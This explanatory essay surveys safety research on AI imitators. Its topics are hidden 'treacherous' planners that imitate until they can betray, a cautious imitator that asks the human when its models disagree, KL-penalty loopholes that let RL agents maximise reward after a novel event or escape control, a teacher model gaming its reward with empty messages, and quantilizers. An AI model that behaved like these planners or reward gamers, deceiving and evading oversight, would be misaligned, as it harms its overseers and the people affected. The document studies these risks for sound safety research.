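This argument gives a decent reason to expect the planner to decay, but the speed of decay depends on training details it doesn't specify. A gradient update changes a parameter only if a small change in it would alter the prediction. If the planner outputs yes so strongly that small changes to its parameters don't alter the answer, the updates will barely change them, and an idle planner could remain in the network for a long time. However, many training methods also shrink parameters that do no useful work, which would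 help to remove it.

Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, and they trust it less than arguments that hold for any network design. Some networks pass information through the same parameters repeatedly, or use the same parameters in several places, so the planner and the imitator could overlap. They compare this case to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and then trains on pictures alone. It will gradually get worse at naming artists because the shared parameters adapt to the pictures. The ability to decide whether to imitate should fade in a similar way.

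Overlap still makes the problem harder, because the planner might be the part that works out what the manager would do. Replacing it with a constant would then ruin the imitation, so training could remove only the question of whether to keep imitating her. That would remove the motive for betrayal but leave a strong planner in the network, and dropping one question might save little computation.

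It is also uncertain whether the honest network has the shorter description. Cohen argued about this with several commenters in 2021, under a forum post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He reasoned that a hidden planner has to work out the truth about the manager and also decide when to betray, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler on its own. One commenter replied that a part of a program is not always shorter than the whole. A program that prints a million digits of pi can be far shorter than a list of those digits. Similarly, a short description of a clever planner might produce an accurate model of the manager that would take much longer to write out directly.

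Cohen's argument would still work if engineers could extract the reasoning the planner uses to describe the person it imitates, and run that reasoning without the planner. The commenter thought this was the hard part. If engineers could do it, they could use the simplest model and stop worrying.

### Asking when the models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can be safe even if some of its models of the demonstrator are hidden planners. It keeps learning while it works, and sometimes it asks the demonstrator to choose. In 2019 Cohen had proposed asking when the imitator expected to learn enough from the answer. This imitator asks when plausible models disagree, in five steps:

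1. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight. The list can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered.
2. Each time the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator increases the weight of the models that predicted the action well, relative to the others. Its own actions do not affect the weights.
3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those above it.
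4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. Those lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator and does what she chooses.

Suppose a lender offers the office a very large loan, and the only actions are to sign or decline. The imitator has three models of the manager, and α is 0.01. These numbers are invented.

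| Model of the manager | Weight | Probability of declining | Probability of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden planner | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| B: accurate model | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| C: slightly wrong model | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The imitator keeps all three models, since even C has 5 percent of the total weight and the threshold is 1 percent. It has a 1 percent chance of declining without help, a 2 percent chance of signing without help, and a 97 percent chance of asking the manager. If she answers as model B predicts, the total probability of signing is 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4 percent. An imitator that averaged the three models by weight would have a 70 percent chance of signing.

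The same rule causes little trouble in ordinary cases. When a courier proposes Tuesday and every model gives "accept" a probability of 0.95 and "decline" 0.05, the lowest probabilities add up to one, so the imitator does not ask.

Her answer about the loan also changes the weights. If she declines, the hidden planner's weight falls from 70 percent to about 2 percent. If she then declines a second loan, and each model made the same prediction as it did for the first, the hidden planner's weight falls to about 0.02 percent and the imitator drops it.

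Model B, the accurate model, protects the company even though it starts with much less weight than the planner. As long as it is among the models kept, the imitator is no more likely to take any given action unaided than the manager would be. Asking her can add at most her own probability of taking that action, so no single action becomes more than twice as likely as it would be with her in charge.

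This protection works only if α is low enough. If α were 0.3, the imitator would drop model B, which has only 26 percent of the combined weight of A and B, and would drop C as well. That would leave only the hidden planner, and the imitator would sign with probability 0.99.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues assume that one model on the list describes the demonstrator exactly. If that model's starting weight is w, the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the loan example, where α is 0.01 and w is 0.25, this lower bound is 96 percent.

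They also limit how often the imitator asks. If q is the probability of asking at a given step, and the demonstrator has A possible actions, then

expected sum of q³ over all time ≤ s, where s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but its probability of asking must shrink for the sum to stay finite. In the loan example, s is 216 million. An imitator that handled 100 actions a day could ask about every one for more than 8,000 years without exceeding the limit.

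In practice the imitator can ask for help much less often than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three clients. She picks four features, such as a Michelin star or vegetarian options, with probabilities that suit each client. The imitator began with about half a million models of her. A client quit if the recommendations fitted some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients requested a restaurant at about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of their requests. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case would be around 2 × 10^50.

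The main result concerns events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Suppose an event has probability p if she chooses every action for t steps. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the accurate model stays among those kept, is at most

t² × s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t² × s / (27p)

As p approaches zero, x grows and the bound approaches zero. So if the manager is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe, her imitator is also unlikely to cause one. This result also requires that an action have the same effects whether she or the imitator chose it.

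The bound falls very slowly as p shrinks. With the loan example's numbers and a single day of 100 actions, it drops below one only if p is below about 10^−5,600. The simple doubling argument gives a tighter bound over such a short period. If no action becomes more than twice as likely, 100 actions can multiply an event's probability by at most 2^100, or about 10^30, so an event with probability 10^−40 rises to at most about 10^−10.

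Both figures leave out the chance that the imitator drops the accurate model, which could be as high as 4 percent here. Reducing that chance to one in a million would require an α 40,000 times smaller. The limit on asking would then be 64 trillion times higher, because it grows with the inverse cube of α. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better proof could improve it. The current proof shows that this kind of caution can contain hidden planners in principle, but it gives no useful figure for a real office.

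### How many questions would hidden planners force?

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented this result as a limit on what a learned planner inside an imitator could accomplish. The longest argument in the comments was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. One commenter imagined many hidden planners, each waiting for a different occasion to misbehave. Since the imitator can't tell which of them is accurate, it has to ask on every occasion. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and the commenter thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14).

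Cohen accepted the example and said that his proven bound was even worse. But he expected a real learner to make much faster progress at first, since most wrong models make mistakes almost immediately. After that, only models that predict the person well are left, and the number of questions depends mainly on the weight of the treacherous models relative to the accurate one. Five years of records could give the office imitator this early progress by greatly increasing the accurate model's weight relative to clumsy models, but they would not increase it relative to planners that copy the manager perfectly.

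Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for a simplified case with two actions and models that make definite predictions. Let ε be an upper limit on the total starting weight of the hidden planners, and δ a lower limit on the starting weight of the accurate model. The imitator acts only if all surviving models predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh the rest by more than ε, a lead too large for the hidden planners to account for. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, this is about 1,020 questions.

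Whether the rule helps depends on the ratio ε/δ. The first commenter thought the ratio could well be 2^100 or more, which would make the rule useless. The commenter wrote that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising if the honest version took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen's best guess was that the honest version would be shorter.

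Cohen also pointed out that one question to the demonstrator is enough to stop a single hidden planner, however much weight it has. The danger comes from many planners that misbehave at different times. He doubted that they would stagger their attempts this way, because each would prefer the best moment for its own purposes and would gain nothing by wearing out the demonstrator to help the others.

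The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that if there are a billion competent hidden planners and the demonstrator will answer only a billion questions, some planner should do at least as well as the billionth-best opportunity allows. The commenter added that if a treacherous model's description is 100 bits shorter than the honest model's, padding it with useless bits gives about 2^100 variants that are still no longer than the honest one. Cohen replied that the imitator queries the demonstrator whenever a planner departs from the accurate model, so it doesn't have to guess in advance which moments are dangerous. A planner that anticipated this would predict that it could not succeed. They did not settle the matter, and it probably can't be settled without knowing how the lengths of the descriptions compare.

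### What the theorems leave out

A computer could run this imitator in principle if the list of models were restricted to programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input, but in practice it would have to compare an enormous number of programs. Today's neural networks don't do this, and usually make each prediction with a single set of parameters. One commenter expected efficient learners in general to run one hypothesis most of the time, so an imitator that runs many could need far more computation.

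Engineers could approximate the method by training several networks and asking the manager when they disagree. Menda and colleagues tried something similar in 2019, and Cohen and colleagues report that it made their imitator more robust. The theorem does not apply to such a group, however, because nothing guarantees that one of the networks is accurate. Networks trained on the same record in the same way might all contain the same flaw, in which case they could agree on a mistake and the imitator would not ask the manager.

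A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian, but withdrew the objection after learning that the Bayesian part represented the training process. The commenter still thought that most of the danger lay in the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating. That seems right, but so does another participant's reply that hidden planners are a problem even for perfect Bayesians, so solving that case is progress.

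Another weakness is that the model must be exactly accurate. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic in many settings and suggest, without proving it, that a close approximation might be enough. The world also does not always respond to the manager and her imitator in the same way. For example, a supplier who knows that a machine is answering might try tricks that would never work on her.

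The imitator also needs her to remain available, so developers can't freeze it after training and run millions of copies without supervision. One commenter worried about what would happen if many cautious systems paused for human input at the same moment.

Finally, all these guarantees compare the imitator with the person it copies. If the manager would abuse a national budget one time in ten, the theorem gives no reason to expect her imitator to do so less often. Asking her does not help either, because she might choose to abuse it herself.

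## Can an imitator plan better than the people it copies?

An imitator can outdo the person it copies without containing a hidden planner. An office manager sometimes misreads a date and books the movers for the wrong Saturday. An imitator that always gives her most probable answer will book the right one, because she gets it right more often than not. It does her job better because it makes fewer mistakes, not necessarily because it plans better. Knowing what makes one human planner better than another helps distinguish better planning from fewer mistakes.

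### How far ahead people plan

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured how far ahead people plan in four-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Four-in-a-row has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so playing well requires looking ahead, but the game is simple enough to model precisely.

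Researchers wrote a program meant to choose moves the way people do. It judges a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and giving each a weight. It then explores the most promising move, the opponent's best reply, the best answer to that, and so on, dropping lines that look poor. It also ignores some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. After being fitted separately to each of 40 players, it predicted about 41 percent of the moves left out of the fitting, on a board with up to 36 squares to choose from. Thirty observers who watched clips of play could tell the program from people only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

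The program's planning depth is the number of moves in the sequence it rates best for both sides. It matched people best at a depth of four to six moves, which probably overstates how far ahead people plan. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that the later moves in such a plan are less precise than the first few, and that the estimate falls if the program stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change.

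Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 points on Elo, the usual chess rating system. A player with a 90-point advantage should score about 63 percent against the weaker player. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the points gained to planning deeper, though only by about one move, and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, with a loss of about 7 from slightly worse judgement of positions.

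Players with 20 seconds a move looked further ahead than players with 5, but they played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places these results in an older debate about whether expertise is mostly pattern recognition or mostly looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate, since a player who recognises patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time.

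People plan to different depths, so four to six moves is not a fixed human limit. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people faced puzzles that needed between one and eight steps of planning, and their first plans were about as deep as each puzzle required. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models newcomers to a game as searching less deeply than experts, whom it models as looking about five moves ahead. An imitator that copies many people therefore has to learn a range of depths and when to use each. The deepest planning in its data may be much deeper than the average.

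### Fewer mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found an exception in chess to the usual view that a system trained to copy flawed experts will copy their flaws (a view restated in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained networks to predict the text of game records from the chess site Lichess. The networks saw the moves and the result but never the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500.

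Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to determine its rating. The networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although one passage of the paper puts the weaker of the two nearer 1450. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 percent of the points against one rated 1000.

The gain depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely answer. At temperature 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts people would. A temperature of τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so they sum to one, so a low temperature favours the most likely moves. The ratings of about 1500 come from a temperature of 0.001, at which the network nearly always plays the most likely move.

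An example with three players is enough to show why this works. Each position below has one right move and one wrong move, and each player chooses the wrong move in a different position.

| | Player A | Player B | Player C | Imitator at temperature 1 | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | right | right | wrong | right 2 times in 3 | right |
| Position 2 | right | wrong | right | right 2 times in 3 | right |
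| Position 3 | wrong | right | right | right 2 times in 3 | right |
| Average score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Every player is right two thirds of the time on average, and so is an imitator that copies them faithfully. An imitator that always plays the most common move is right every time. Between these extremes, an imitator is right 80 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 94 percent at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the demonstrators face the same positions and contribute equally, a faithful imitator can never beat the best of them, because its score is an average of theirs. They also proved that an imitator run at a low temperature can outperform a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random, as in the example of the manager and her misread dates.

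The method fails when people make the same mistake. Suppose there is a fourth position in which players A and B fall into a trap that only C sees. The most common move is then a mistake, so the imitator scores three out of four, the same as C. The method can also miss good ideas that few people have. If only one manager in ten would think of leasing the printer instead of buying it, an imitator that always makes the most common choice will never lease one.

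This may be why the network that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Moves did vary less as the rating limit rose, but this could be measured mainly in openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The gains stopped at a modest level. In the same tests, Stockfish was rated 1552 at level 1 and 2142 at level 5.

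Lowering the temperature also doesn't make the network search deeper. It analyses the position exactly as before, and only the choice among its predicted moves changes. On average, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was concentrated in a few positions, as one would expect if the network was avoiding blunders. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

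Avoiding slips could still matter a lot in a long plan. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, the manager gets each one right 90 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins it. She will complete it about once in 200 attempts. An imitator that always takes her most likely action will complete it nearly every time. She would probably have chosen each step herself, so this isn't superhuman planning, but her failure rate would be a poor guide to what the imitator can do. That weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument that a system that took over would be a very poor imitation of a human. Users already prefer to run imitators at a low temperature, even though this makes them less faithful copies.

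An imitator may also do better than the people it copies because it never learns some of their mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model learned to classify images from the answers of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, and did significantly better than AlexNet. The manager's restraint with the reserve fund could disappear in much the same way, because nothing in the training distinguishes a safeguard from an error.

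### More knowledge than any one person

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up the chess result in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which tested several ways for a model to outperform everyone it learned from. They invented a world of people, places and occupations, and simulated experts who each knew part of it. They trained language models on short paragraphs the experts wrote, then asked the models questions about facts in that world.

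When the experts' errors were random, the models did better than the experts they copied, much as the chess networks had. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly, because the experts' right answers matched while their wrong ones were scattered.

However, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and then a vote does not help. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about leases 90 percent of the time and about removals 50 percent of the time, and the office manager is the reverse, so each averages 70 percent. If lawyers write 90 percent of the text about leases and managers write 90 percent of the text about removals, a faithful imitator is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 percent of the time on each subject. If lawyers and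 managers wrote equal amounts about each subject, the imitator would be right 70 percent of the time.

Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts, a and b, as

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is the share of the text on that question that each expert writes. Experts who know a subject better must tend to write more of the text about it. In the experiments, experts who each knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts could produce a model with near-perfect accuracy, if there were enough of them and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

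Combining facts that no single expert knew was harder. A typical question required one fact to identify a person or place and a second fact about that person or place, each known to a different expert. A model trained on 80,000 questions that combined facts within a single field answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. More varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37 percent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60 percent.

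A plan to move an office abroad would draw on lease law, customs rules and payroll, and perhaps none of the people an imitator learned from knows all three. An imitator that does could produce a plan that none of them would have found. But a good manager with the same information and help from a lawyer and a customs agent might well find it too, so the plan need not be superhuman. The comparison is weaker when the information would fill a large library, because no manager could read it all, but most of the imitator's advantage would still come from knowing more.

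These experiments used small models and invented facts. Abreu and colleagues also say that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery, which an imitator would presumably need to learn to plan in a way no demonstrator does.

### Is human ability a ceiling?

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether we should expect AI that learns by predicting people to surpass them, and found little earlier discussion of the question. Others have since given quite different answers.

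Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to expect pure imitation to generalise beyond the people it imitates. But they think a model that predicts text might be able to predict people more capable than any it has seen. For example, someone could ask it to continue a memo by the best office manager who ever lived. No such memo exists, so the model would have to work out how good managers differ from average ones and go further in the same direction. The chess experiment did not test this because the networks never saw ratings, so nobody could ask the one trained on players rated up to 1500 to play like players rated 2000.

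Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a request describes work that no human or group of humans could do, the model may infer that the author is an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a one in a thousand chance that an AI is the author, and that people would produce a plan this good one time in a million and a superhuman AI one time in ten. The odds are then about 100 to 1 that the author is an AI, and the model will write what it predicts that AI would write, including whatever the AI might be hiding. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise users to request only what the model is capable of producing. Requesting more adds risk without adding ability, because the model doesn't become more capable by predicting a more capable author.

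*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that imitation would not keep AI at a human level. The paper notes that developers train models on nearly all sources of written text, so a model could plan with more knowledge than any individual has. It adds that such a model could act faster, write and use its own software tools, search through possibilities on a scale no person could manage, and work with millions of copies of itself.

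This is a convincing case that an AI system built around an imitator could accomplish more than any person, but it is less convincing as a claim about imitation, because most of the advantages come from elsewhere. Running faster or in many copies doesn't make any single plan better. Search software can, and the example given is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, but AlphaGo didn't copy its searching from people. The office manager could also run a program that finds the cheapest delivery routes. An imitator would have an edge if it could write such programs for problems that nobody had thought to automate.

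Yudkowsky disputes the ceiling for a different reason in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer could have picked two primes and multiplied them, but the model has to factor 8,633 to predict the primes. A model that predicts the results section of a scientific paper has to guess how the experiment came out, while the researchers only had to report it. The model also has a fixed number of steps to predict each word, even if the text took someone days to write.

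He also compares the model to an actress who plays a person so well that she knows which mistakes that person will make. Performing those mistakes does not make her equally prone to them. He argues that training keeps rewarding better prediction long after the model has become as capable as the people it predicts.

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that the training task has no ceiling at human ability. Several objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the task is harder than being a human. One argued that being a human has no such ceiling either, since cleverer people do better at nearly everything people try. Another pointed out that we can infer little from a perfect score on the task about what a particular network, with its limited size and design, will achieve. Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower reading, that the task doesn't stop at a human level of difficulty.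 That seems right, but it implies only that training would reward greater ability if the network could acquire it.

The actress also shows the limits of his argument, because the audience sees the character's plans however clever the actress is. Similarly, an imitator that predicts the manager very well will still book the movers the way she would, mistakes included. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats this as a practical problem for developers, who might train a very capable model on human examples and get only human-level work from it. So Hubinger and colleagues can be right about what a pure imitator will do even if Yudkowsky is right about what it may be able to do.

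The hidden ability could still become planning ability, because planning depends on predicting consequences, and a base model learns to do that from text that records how things turned out. Suppose it learns to forecast the results of business decisions better than any manager can. Someone could then ask it what would happen under each of 500 possible leases and have a simple program choose the one with the best predicted result. Together, the model and the program might plan better than any person, although the model was trained only to predict text. How much better would depend on whether its forecasts were still accurate for options that nobody in the data had tried.

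### How much of the gain is better planning?

The evidence so far suggests that very little of an imitator's advantage over the people it copies comes from better planning. In chess, lowering the temperature improves play only by reducing mistakes, because the network's analysis of each position stays the same. The models in the invented world gained from fewer mistakes and wider knowledge. None of these experiments shows a pure imitator searching further ahead than the people it copied, but none measured search depth.

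Researchers could use the four-in-a-row program to test whether an imitator plans better than the people it copies. They would train a network on human games, let it play at a low temperature, and fit the program to its moves as they would for a person. Van Opheusden and colleagues have access to games from 1.2 million users of a mobile version, so there should be enough data. If the imitator's lapses of attention nearly vanished while its planning depth stayed at four to six moves, that would support Cohen's picture of an imitator as a more reliable human. A depth of ten would be much closer to what Krueger feared. The program's estimates might not be accurate for a network that chooses moves very differently from people, so it would help to include positions where looking ten moves ahead leads to a different move than looking five ahead.

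## What changes when reinforcement learning is added to an imitator?

When the company scores its imitator on money saved, training can reinforce things the office manager would never do. Suppose the model threatens a small supplier with a baseless lawsuit, and the supplier halves its price. Reinforcement learning would make such threats more common because this one saved money, whereas imitation training would make them rarer because the manager never made any.

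Two of Cohen and Hutter's arguments against hidden planners are also much weaker here. They expected training to gradually remove a planner that only approved accurate imitations, but a planner that finds new ways to save money is useful, so training strengthens it. They also thought a planner would have no reason to connect its choices with anything outside a single calculation. But when a model negotiates with a supplier over ten messages, its choices affect the replies it receives, and it scores better if it can predict those effects.

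### What the KL penalty allows

Developers often try to keep some of the safety of imitation by charging the model for behaving differently from the base model. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

The KL penalty is measured in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the actions the trained model actually takes. The weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each bit.

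Suppose the base model would make the baseless threat with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. The way to make the threat certain with the smallest penalty is to keep only the cases in which the base model makes it, in their original proportions. Each of those cases becomes 2^20 times as likely, so the penalty is log2(2^20) = 20 bits. Spread over a year of 25,000 actions, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per action.

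Whether the model pays the 20 bits depends on the reward. The ideal trade-off multiplies the base model's probability for each behaviour by 2^(reward/β) and then rescales the results so they sum to one. Say the company gives one point per thousand dollars saved and sets β to one point per bit. If the model's other options all save the same amount as each other, the odds of the threat are:

| Extra savings from the threat | Odds that the trained model makes it |
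|---|---|
| $10,000 | about 1 to 1,000 |
| $20,000 | even |
| $30,000 | about 1,000 to 1 |

The penalty suppresses the threat when it brings in a little extra money and does almost nothing when it brings in a lot.

A penalty for departing from the manager herself would be much safer. If she would never make the threat, her probability for it is zero, and any model that made it would receive an infinite penalty. But the company has only a model of her, and imitation training barely discourages that model from giving a one-in-a-million chance to something she would never do. The error adds about 0.0000014 bits to the model's training loss each time she could make a threat and doesn't.

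### Why better imitation does not solve the problem

One might hope that an imitator with enough data would stop making such errors. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, proved that more data helps remarkably little, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Their proof brings back Krueger's point that perfect planning has a short description:

1. Take any model of the manager that fits her record. Now write a second model that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on takes whatever actions earn the most reward.
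2. The second model's description is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward and a search for plans that earn a lot of it.
3. The second model therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both predict the record equally well, because the event is not in it, so the data never change this ratio.
4. When the event happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's prediction goes to maximising reward. A reinforcement learning agent can switch to doing that for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

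Suppose, for illustration, that the event is the company's bank balance passing ten million dollars for the first time, and that Δ is 150 bits. A pure imitator might then switch to maximising reward with probability 2^−150, which is negligible. Reinforcement learning can make the switch certain while diverging from the imitator by 150 bits. Even a limit of 0.01 bits per action would allow this, because it adds up to 250 bits over a year of 25,000 actions.

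Whenever something simple happens for the first time, the agent can act in a way that earns close to the maximum reward, by its own model of the world, while incurring only a modest total penalty. The penalty does not grow with how long the agent then acts, and it is no higher if the manager was very safe. One part of Δ depends on the reward the agent aims for and on the probability the imitator gave to events so far. Cohen and colleagues find this part harder to interpret, though any simple pattern in the imitator's accuracy would reduce it.

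More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. The simplest remaining one gets more complicated as the record grows, but more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the record's length, or any other computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a practical problem with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

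They also show that using total variation, a different measure of distance, would be worse. A limit on total variation caps how much probability the agent can move from some behaviours to others. An agent allowed to move 1 percent could put all of that on the actions with the highest expected reward, including actions the manager would never take, even if the model of her were perfect. A KL penalty would at least prevent the agent from taking any action to which the model gives zero probability.

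The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the penalty, but training might not find it. The danger also depends on Cohen and colleagues' stated assumption that the agent is clever enough to see that it could get the most reward by escaping human control, and that no safe strategy would do nearly as well. A real network may also give no weight to "act like the manager until the balance passes ten million, then maximise reward", whereas the ideal imitator must give it some.

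### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether any of this happens in practice by training a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model was Mixtral, which also played the student. After each of the student's replies, a second program scored how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

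Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for each bit of KL divergence from the imitator. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, either the penalty stopped restraining the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy, or the agent never learned much. They instead built a firm limit on the divergence into the network, set at about 14 bits per conversation in some runs and 29 in others.

The trained teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies from the student, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty messages are so short that many such exchanges fit into one conversation. With an allowance of 29 bits, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its allowance in the first few messages. Staying silent after that used almost none, because the base model by then predicted silence. With 14 bits, the teacher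 had only moderate success in keeping the conversation silent.

Under a 14-bit limit, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained teacher's behavior probably differed more from that of real people than from that of the base model. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the teacher was silent about as often as in shorter ones under the 14-bit limit, and more often under the 29-bit limit. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 14-bit version about 85 percent of the time, and to the 29-bit version 89 percent of the time.

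This is good evidence that an agent can take a single penalty for leaving human-like behaviour and then stay away from it with little further penalty. But silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test that part, and their teacher did nothing resembling planning a takeover.

They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The base model would be the cautious imitator from 2022, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the manager gives it. With high probability, this is never higher than the probability that she would take the action, so the penalty for departing from the cautious imitator is at least as large as the penalty for departing from her. If she would never threaten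 a supplier, a policy that might do so would incur an infinite penalty.

This protects the company only from things she would *never* do. If she would make the threat once in a million opportunities, making it certain might take as little as 20 bits. The AI also still has to ask for help and still needs heavy computation. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of networks as a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

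### Picking from the best human-like actions

A limit on each action would avoid the main weakness of the KL penalty, which limits only an average. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described such a method, which she called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by how well they should serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). For example, engineers could use the office imitator to draft 10,000 replies to a landlord, then keep the ten that should save the most money and send one of them at random.

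No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level. If the manager would cause a disaster in one choice in a billion and q is one in a thousand, the quantilizer's rate is at most

10^−9 / 10^−3 = 10^−6

or one choice in a million. A quantilizer with this q has a KL of about 10 bits, and it can make a one-in-a-million threat happen at most about once in a thousand opportunities. An agent free to spend the same 10 bits however it liked could make that threat about 55 percent of the time.

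MIRI adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task to a more dangerous optimiser if people rarely do so. This was more reassuring in 2015 than it is today, because managers now hand work to AI systems every day.

The bound covers only harm that the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the score also leaves out benefits. Perhaps the manager keeps a slow courier because that courier kept the company running during a strike. A quantilizer that ranks couriers by price may drop him, and such losses could be arbitrarily large. If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* draws the same conclusion for fully general tasks, but notes a drawback: imitating human reasoning can basically produce only speed superintelligence,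 not quality superintelligence.

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, when its real task was to stay upright and move forward. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the scores in all three games and did badly at the real task. Quantilizers avoided the worst of these failures and did better than those agents in every game. But only one quantilizer, with q at 0.01 in the hopping game, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

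Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. At 25,000 choices a year, a disaster rate of one in a million per choice comes to about 2.5 percent a year, compared with 0.0025 percent for the manager. The guarantee weakens further when a harmful plan has several steps. Suppose a fraud takes three steps, and the manager would take each with probability one in a thousand, so she would complete the fraud once in a billion opportunities. If the steps all rank highest for savings, a quantilizer with q at one in a thousand is certain to take all three and complete the fraud.

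Engineers can avoid this by treating a whole year's behaviour as one choice, as Carey does for whole games. The bound then holds for the entire year, but the quantilizer can do no better than the best thousandth of the years the manager might have had. That seems a modest improvement for a company hoping for superhuman savings. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to compute good policies for repeated decisions, assuming the hidden harm is a penalty on each step. That assumption fits separate small losses better than a fraud whose steps are harmless on their own.

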